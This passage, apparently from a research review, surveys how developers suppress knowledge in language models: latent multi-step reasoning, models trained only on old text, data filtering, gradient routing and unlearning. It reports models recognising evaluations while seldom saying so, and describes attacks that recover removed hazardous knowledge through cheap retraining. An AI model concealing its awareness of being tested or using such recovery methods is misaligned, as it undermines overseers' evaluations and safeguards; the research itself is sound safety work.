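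The failure depended on the set-up. The same kind of model had some success when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt, and when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. It can't have seen the answers in its training data, because the people don't exist. It recalled the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it made the connection in a little under a third of the cases where it could have. This is probably the most relevant result for suppression, because a deployed system keeps receiving new facts and can connect them to what it has already learned.

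In *Deluding AIs*, a talk from March 2025, Evans thought that models would probably struggle with more than two steps of this silent reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt tested models on questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon).

| Model | Two-step questions correct | Three-step questions correct |
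|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from tests in which Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers contain no hint about the answer, but they let the network do more computation before it replies. Adding them raised Gemini's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%.

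Because all the facts were real, memorised answers are harder to rule out than in the experiments with invented people. Greenblatt combined unrelated subjects that few documents would connect, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 was presumably trained on many of the same facts but did far worse, so memory seems unlikely to account for most of the gain. There is also a small chance that Gemini used hidden reasoning, because its interface doesn't let users switch reasoning off.

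What one generation of models fails to infer without writing out its reasoning has been a poor guide to what the next generation can do. In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. The first test, posted on a prediction market, was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts.

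Small models can fail at even simpler inferences. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion weights. Each prompt gave the birth years of three people and linked other people to them, for example by stating that Bob and Ann shared a birth year. The models had to supply Bob's birth year, and none reliably beat a one-in-three guess. The 8-billion-weight models of the standard design reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated text. Balesni and colleagues got some correct answers from a Llama model of this size with the facts in its prompt, but Meta had trained it on far more text and fine-tuned it. Allen-Zhu suspects that a larger model would learn two-step questions but fail at three-step ones.

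### Models that have read only old text

Invented spouses and renamed cities are very different from the knowledge that developers want to suppress. Training a model only on old text withholds far more, since it leaves out everything people have found out since. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they built a "modern twin" with the same design and trained it on text from the web, using the same amount of computation.

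Levine and colleagues tested whether models of this kind could learn to program, which no author of 1930 could have explained. The models received a few example programs in Python and had 100 attempts at each problem. They solved far fewer problems than their modern counterparts, though results improved slowly with model size. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.

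Leaked text is unlikely to explain that solution. But the researchers had given the model examples of Python in its context, so the test measured how well a model learns something new from examples. Working out from old books that people could build programmable computers would be much harder.

The researchers also found clear leaks. Modern text can get into an old collection through a wrong catalogue date or an editor's introduction to a later edition. They built a filter to catch phrases too modern for a document's supposed date, but it missed some. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues had noticed this knowledge in an earlier version with 7 billion weights. The larger model also reproduced some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

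A shrewd newspaper reader in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president. But talkie also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act, although it gave the wrong year, and nobody could have inferred that title. Arbitrary details like this are good evidence of a leak because no other information points to them.

Leaks also complicate a more ambitious measurement. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and calculated how surprising each one was to talkie. Events after 1930 were more surprising, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which surprise levelled off. Facts from the 1930s and 1940s had leaked, so the lower surprise for those decades may partly reflect memory rather than foresight.

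### The Einstein test

Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Training a model this way would be a severe test of whether withholding a theory works when the evidence for it remains in the training data.

Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis is a similar attempt, using models trained on text from before 1900. The model card that Hla published as mhla, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a version with 3.29 billion weights, about a quarter as many as talkie has. Hla trained it first on general text and then on five passes through a collection of physics texts, all from before 1900. The later stages were fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning aimed at discovery.

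According to the card, the project's standard base model "includes some post-1900 data", and Hla trained a separate one without it. If a model built on the standard version appeared to rediscover modern physics, it might only be recalling its training data. Reinforcement learning can also leak information. It strengthens rewarded answers, so a judge with knowledge of modern physics can steer a model towards that physics through the rewards, without showing it any modern documents. Levine and colleagues saw a mild stylistic effect of this kind when they used a current Claude model as the judge for talkie. After training, the smaller talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

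Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't pass such a test. Zahavy distinguishes three forms of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. Induction finds a rule that fits many observed cases. Abduction invents an explanation for something surprising, which may require inventing a new rule.

Zahavy thinks that general relativity required abduction. Induction would have needed data that Newton's theory failed to fit, and there was hardly any. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Deduction couldn't have produced the theory either, because deduction starts from axioms and Einstein had to find new ones, which he did through thought experiments based on physical sensation. In Zahavy's view, language models have nothing equivalent and are "structurally incapable"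 of this abduction, though they could plausibly deduce the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

The historical case is less one-sided than this suggests. As Zahavy recounts, experimenters from Newton to Loránd Eötvös had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration matches the pull of gravity on it, eventually to about one part in a billion. Einstein made this match a starting point of general relativity. A strong hint was therefore already in print, but no one before him had treated it as one. Einstein's reliance on physical imagination also doesn't show that nothing else would have worked.

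Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree with Zahavy about what AI has achieved so far. As of July 2026, they knew of no AI system that had successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework in physics. But they see growing evidence against any fundamental limit on AI creativity. They attribute the gap to judgement about which of many new ideas is worth years of work. Scientists rarely write that judgement down, so models have little text to learn it from.

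Even if Zahavy is right, that offers little reassurance to most developers who want to suppress knowledge, because very few of them want to hide an undiscovered theory of physics. A model needs only familiar rules and ordinary evidence to infer that a false report would meet a deadline, or that a task is probably a test. In Imran and colleagues' results, GPT-4o already performed a simple form of abduction by choosing the best of three explanations it had learned about.

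### From small models to frontier systems

Models trained on old text are weak for reasons that have little to do with inference. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's training text comes from scanned pages full of misread letters. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If such a model failed to rediscover something, that would therefore be very weak evidence about what the strongest systems of late 2026 can infer.

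Open problems in mathematics are a better test of those systems, because no document can contain an answer that nobody knows. Shalyt and colleagues describe two such results. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. The construction was hard to understand at first, but mathematicians later explained why it succeeded and generalised it.

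These results show that AI can reach important conclusions that its training data never contained. They are weaker evidence about what a system will infer while it is doing something else, because in mathematics someone has already posed the question. Mathematical results also follow from axioms and require no measurements, whereas the outcome of an experiment that nobody described to a model may not follow from the biology it knows. Frontier mathematics therefore gives more reason to worry about models inferring facts that reasoning alone can reach, such as a flaw in the checks on an agent's work, than about them inferring laboratory procedures.

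### Recognising a test

Models often infer that they are being evaluated, even though developers would rather they didn't. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

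The 80% doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real use, because a model that called everything a test would score 100%. That also depends on how often it mistakes real work for a test. If it did so 40% of the time, its calling a task a test would only double the odds that the task was one, compared with a tenfold increase if it did so 8% of the time. Whatever that rate is, the fall in disclosure is a problem for a developer who looks for evaluation awareness in what the model writes.

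A summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that the model's internal states showed it privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. This figure and the 80% come from different methods, so the gap between them doesn't mean that awareness fell. Written remarks about being tested were about 30% more common than with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrases them. The clear cases came mostly from extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for the later Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized".

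Evaluation awareness may come as much from leaks as from inference. A model may have seen the test itself during training, or read articles describing such tests. It may also notice that a scenario is implausible, such as one in which it is told that a misaligned AI has stolen it. Published rates don't distinguish between these sources. A developer could separate them by writing new tests, keeping them private, and giving them to a model trained without any text about AI evaluation. Any remaining awareness would have to come from the scenarios and the model's general knowledge.

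## Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering has the best experimental record of any form of suppression. A developer who keeps a subject out of the pretraining text doesn't have to find and erase it in the trained weights. Several teams have shown that models trained this way know very little about the missing subject, and that restoring the knowledge usually takes more work than undoing a safeguard added after training.

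### Filtering out hazardous biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues had to search an enormous collection of documents, so they designed a filter with a first stage that needs little computation and a more careful second stage. The first stage is a blocklist. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then looked for those terms in all the training data. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. The filter discards any document if the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is hazardous exceeds a set threshold. A complete run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips. The classifier used 0.83%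 as much computation as training the model.

The blocklist did most of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For both filtered models, they discarded every document in the main pretraining data that the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier for only one of the two models, and only on the last 50 billion tokens. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

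Before testing the models, O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP-Bio, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the strongest post-training safeguards, which had suppressed the knowledge more completely. The filtered models showed no noticeable decline in general knowledge or common sense.

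When the researchers attacked the models with further training, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. This suggests that the filtered models had little hidden knowledge of the subject for an attacker to recover.

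Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps would still cost only about $50 in chip time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining that text to be the harder part.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in their context. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models knew almost nothing about the subject, but they did well when they could read the abstract. The abstracts contained the answers, so this doesn't show that the models could have inferred them. One of the post-training safeguards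 stopped the model from using the abstracts by disrupting the way it processes the subject, but this failed when the researchers combined the abstracts with further training. A developer who filters the data therefore still needs controls on prompts and search tools.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, yet the model picked up some basic French. A few documents contained stray French phrases, such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" in the middle of an English sentence. Someone filtering whole documents has to either leave such phrases in or throw away the English around them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this as a reason to filter individual tokens.

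They tried it with medicine, which stands in for a dangerous subject because small models can't do much that is dangerous. They wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology, the closest neighbouring subject. A classifier first labels each token as medical or not. It reads the words on both sides, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of dealing with the medical tokens:

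- With masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but training doesn't adjust its weights to predict them.
- With removal, a placeholder also replaces the medical tokens, so the model never sees them.

Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can learn something about medical words from the text that follows them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that training a filtered model takes an amount of computation *C*, and that an unfiltered model needs only *C*\* to become equally good at predicting medical text. Then:

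compute slowdown = *C* / *C*\*

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The model with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation, and it scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Some of the filtered models' written answers were fluent nonsense, including a statement that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

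The figure of 7,000 is less exact than it looks, presumably because it comes from extending the trend line to models smaller than any Rathi and Radford trained. They gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size, so the computation grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. Training the largest model took about 870 times as much computation as training the smallest, and a slowdown of 7,000 lies outside that range.

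### Why the effect grew with scale

Filtering had a bigger effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion weights in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They suspect that a small model improves at any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned most of these, so further improvement depends more on facts about the subject, which filtering withholds.

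A growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Suppose that the error on medical text falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for unfiltered models and more slowly, in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), for filtered ones. If the two curves start from the same point, an unfiltered model needs only *C*^(*b*/*a*) to match a filtered model trained with *C*, so:

compute slowdown = *C* / *C*^(*b*/*a*) = *C*^(1 − *b*/*a*)

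If *b* is half of *a*, using 100 times as much computation multiplies the slowdown by ten. The filtered model's error also falls, but more slowly than the unfiltered model's. A developer worried about what a model can do, rather than how it compares with another model, should look at the error itself.

Maiwald and colleagues saw both effects in protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Over that range of sizes, scores for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered model's gain was therefore about 36% as large, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. Some of that gain may come from close relatives of viral proteins in other organisms, which this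 filter left in the data.

These experiments measure how well fairly small models predict text or answer short questions, so they don't show what a large reasoning model could work out. Medicine is also full of facts that are hard to infer, such as the names and doses of drugs. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few passages that slipped through the filter or a few examples in its context. They think filtering would still help, because the model would have to reason at length in its chain of thought, where a monitor could notice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

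### Bad labels

A filter needs accurate labels, and nobody can label hundreds of billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked 600 medical features in an existing Google model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature at all, to catch a whole phrase like "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

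Even the researchers' best classifier disagreed with these labels 11% of the time. To see how much errors matter, the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models on the resulting data. A small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but further errors made less difference once the labels were already poor.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing far more text. Rathi and Radford tried removing up to half of all tokens. An aggressive filter should remove nearly all the medical text but leave enough of everything else for a large model to learn the other subjects. As models grew, this improved the trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but it also made the models worse in all areas.

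Scale may also make missed documents more dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately poisoned training data, which found that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous text works the same way, a filter that misses one document in a thousand becomes less adequate as the dataset grows. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, still learned from later text that a careful filter missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that internet text comes in many languages, and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

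### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Gradient routing tries to make missed documents matter less. During training, the computer works out how to adjust each weight to reduce the error on the current example, and these adjustments follow what mathematicians call the gradient. A developer can block some of the adjustments and so influence where in the network the model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues use a version in which they reserve a small share of the weights in every layer for the target knowledge. Training then treats each example according to its label:

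| Label | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Target knowledge | Only the reserved weights change |
| Harmless | The reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them |
| None, because the classifier is unsure | All the weights can change, as in ordinary training |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which should delete the target knowledge.

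Gradient routing differs most from filtering in how it handles unlabelled examples. If a filter misses a hazardous document, the document stays in the data and the whole network learns from it. In gradient routing, the labelled examples have already made the reserved weights good at the subject. When an unlabelled document on the same subject appears, those weights contribute most to the prediction and therefore receive most of the adjustment, an effect researchers call absorption.

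Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. Larger models leaked less, although the largest tested was tiny by current standards.

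In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the biology, the same as for a model whose developers had filtered out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology. Gradient routing slowed training by about 6%. They expect the resulting models to be as able as filtered ones to use dangerous information in their context.

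Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, and a single training run could replace five because the developer can switch each module on or off separately. With half the labels missing, deleting modules was clearly better. It left the model as good at the deleted subjects as an unfiltered model is after 60% of its training, while filtering left it as good as an unfiltered model is after 85%.

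In Rathi and Radford's terms, these are slowdowns of only about 1.7 and 1.2. The gap between these figures and 7,000 shows how much a slowdown depends on the subject, the labels and the rest of the training data. The largest use of gradient routing so far is in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies it to unwanted behaviours in models with up to 32 billion weights.

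### The cost to nearby knowledge

Removing a subject from the training data also removes some of what related subjects depend on. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this in *DETER* while testing a way to strengthen filtering. They filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step in reverse on the most medical of those documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows their results for models with about a billion weights. The first two columns of figures give the increase in error on exam-style questions, relative to an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered one.

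| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | Tokens to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reverse steps | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

All three methods damaged the model's knowledge of biology as well as medicine. Token filtering did more than twice as much damage to biology as document filtering, because it removed much more medical knowledge. The reverse steps did the most damage to medicine relative to the damage to biology, and relearning after them took 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text on which the model had trained.

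The last column also shows that a compute slowdown doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, relearning after token removal took nearly nine times as much text as after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's test it took just over twice as much. Both ratios are far smaller than the ratio between the compute slowdowns of 7,000 and 30. The amounts of text are also far smaller than the hundreds of millions of tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The different criteria for relearning probably explain much of this difference, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, while WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts.

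Some useful knowledge can't be separated from the knowledge developers want to leave out. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that this is true of dual-use science in general, and proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data with a marker in front of them. The model then learns to recognise what it should refuse to discuss, but it also keeps the knowledge.

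### What developers filter now

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. In 2025, Anthropic described using a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues name two biology models whose developers left out some viral data. Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins. Other developers have barely started filtering out dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

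It is hard to tell how well filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what four developers (Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) had published about their filtering in 2025, and found no precise account of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. There is some evidence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI fine-tuned them to be harmful and found that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. But Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own research as finding the data filter ineffective, so filtering may have had little to do with that result.

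In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, filtering all viruses out of the training data made predictions about mutations much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the influenza family. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there could fall the most. Reporting only the average for all viruses would have been misleading about the filter's effect on influenza. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in chip time.

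### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues similarly find that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, while removing a niche topic or trying to prevent toxic language does not.

For niche topics, the reason may be that a narrow filter leaves related facts in place. If a filter removes only a particular result in virology, the training data still contains facts from which a model could work it out. Removing all of virology would remove most of those facts too.

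Filtering seems to fail on behaviours for a different reason. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no such knowledge, and a model that has never seen toxic text may also be worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford found no such problem with medicine. When they trained a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training.

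Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to text about AI evaluation and oversight, such as descriptions of the traps that testers set, but they did not test this. Their expectation is plausible for the design of a particular monitoring system, which few documents describe, but much less plausible for deception in general. Novels, news stories and court records all contain the idea that a false report can hide a missed deadline, and a filter that caught every instance would leave very little text about people.

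## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Developers often find out what a model knows only after they have trained it, when filtering the data would mean paying to train it again. Unlearning alters the finished model instead. The developer collects a forget set, which is text about the target knowledge, and a retain set, which is text the model should handle as well as before. A short round of further training then makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance steady on the retain set. This reliably lowers scores on tests of the target knowledge, but lower scores don't establish that the knowledge is gone, and most of the research since 2024 has been about whether it is.

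### Raising the loss on target text

Training normally reduces a quantity called the loss. For each token in a text, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The simplest unlearning methods turn this around for the forget set. In the form that Deeb and Roger tested, known as gradient difference, training minimises

*L*(*θ*) = −*L*_forget(*θ*) + *α* *L*_retain(*θ*)

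Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L*_forget and *L*_retain are the average losses on the two sets, and *α* sets how much the retain set counts. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total by making the model worse at predicting the forget set. Setting *α* to zero gives gradient ascent, the method that came closest to success in the deep unlearning experiments.

The loss on the target text grows without limit as the probability the model gives the right token shrinks. It is 0.7 at a probability of one half and 6.9 at one in a thousand. Training to raise it can therefore continue indefinitely, making the model ever more wrong about the target text, and may wreck other abilities. One alternative, called maximising entropy, trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens when it reads target text, which gives training a definite end point.

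### Scrambling what the later layers receive

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

*L* = E_F ‖*h*(*x*) − *c* *u*‖² + *α* E_R ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

The symbols are as follows:

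- E_F and E_R are averages over texts *x* from the forget set and the retain set.
- *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the altered model reads *x*, averaged over the tokens of *x*.
- *h*₀(*x*) is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model.
- *u* is a direction of length one, which the developer picks at random at the start and then keeps fixed.
- *c* is a number that sets how far along *u* the activations should go.
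- *α* is the weight on the retain set, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance.

The first term pushes the activations for all target text towards the same meaningless point, *c* *u*. The second keeps the activations for other text where they were. The layers above the chosen one then receive much the same signal for every hazardous question. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes the model less confident in the tokens it generates, so it writes errors or gibberish. They also found that RMU works poorly in middle and later layers, where the original activations are often longer than *c*. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts *c* to the length of the activations.

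The team that built the WMDP questions also developed this approach. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes an early version that used a direction meant to lead from an expert's state of knowledge to a novice's, instead of a random direction. It cut the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing scores 25%). The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

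Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge in two ways. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, could predict the right answers only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt to extract an answer produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded within 50 steps on the original model. They concluded that their method did more than hide the information, but they had changed the weights in only three layers, so anything the other layers stored about the subject remained.

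### Hiding an answer and deleting the information

Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues took a model that had undergone unlearning and removed certain directions from its activations as it ran, without changing its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Unlearning had presumably left the answers in the weights and only stopped the model from giving them.

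Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of deletion, using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose that history had gone the other way and the answer were 1949. If unlearning really deleted the answer, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, with *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the weights after training and *U* for the unlearning process,

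*I*(*U*(*θ*), *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. One could picture training many models in each of the two histories and applying unlearning to all of them. After a true deletion, an expert with full access to the weights could do no better than chance at sorting the models by history. A model that has only learned to refuse the question would fail, and so would one with a scrambled layer.

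The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the model's knowledge. Nobody can directly check whether a model meets it, because there is only one history to train on. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test that can reveal hidden information without that direct check.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

In one experiment, "Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tests unlearning on a list of 20th-century events and their years. It splits the facts into five groups of 157 and applies unlearning to all five in Llama 3 8B, using plain sentences. It then simulates an attacker by retraining the model on four of the groups, written as multiple-choice questions, and testing it on the fifth. Knowing the year of one event hardly helps anyone date another, so the retraining shouldn't teach the model the fifth group. But it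 may undo whatever was stopping the model from answering such questions, and so bring back facts that were only hidden.

Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Both accuracies are for the fifth group. The study tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%. For facts the model had learned in pretraining, every recovery rate was at least 88%. Even after RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates.

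The recovery rate slightly overstates the attacker's success because it includes correct guesses. If a model scores 65% originally and 57% after unlearning and retraining, the recovery rate is 88%. Only 80% of the accuracy above the guessing level of 25% has come back, though that is still enough to show that unlearning was far from deleting the knowledge.

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is easier to reverse. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them, including several popular benchmarks, may therefore overestimate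 how well unlearning works on real knowledge.

They also checked that the test could detect information they knew was still in the model. They taught the model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half must still have held the facts. They trained the model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving others, because a general habit of hiding birthdays would be easier to undo. Unlearning cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

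A low score after retraining is harder to interpret. If a method blocked each fact in a separate part of the network, unblocking some facts wouldn't unblock the rest, so the score would be low even though the remaining facts were still in the network. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### Relearning from related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that an attacker who has none of the unlearned facts can sometimes restore a model's knowledge of them by training it on loosely related public text. They made models unlearn the hazardous material behind the WMDP benchmark, then trained them on general information that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. Another model graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and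 rose to 6.2 after this further training, close to the level before unlearning.

Retraining is much more likely to bring back unlearned knowledge when the retraining text is closely related to it. In a harmless version of the experiment, Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", and then unlearn them. Retraining on similar lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought back the whole pair every time. Lists of women's names brought it back in 20% of cases and gibberish in 9%. Recovery also depended on how often the pair had appeared in the original lists. With the longest retraining they tried, the pair always came back if it had appeared seven times and never did if it had appeared once.

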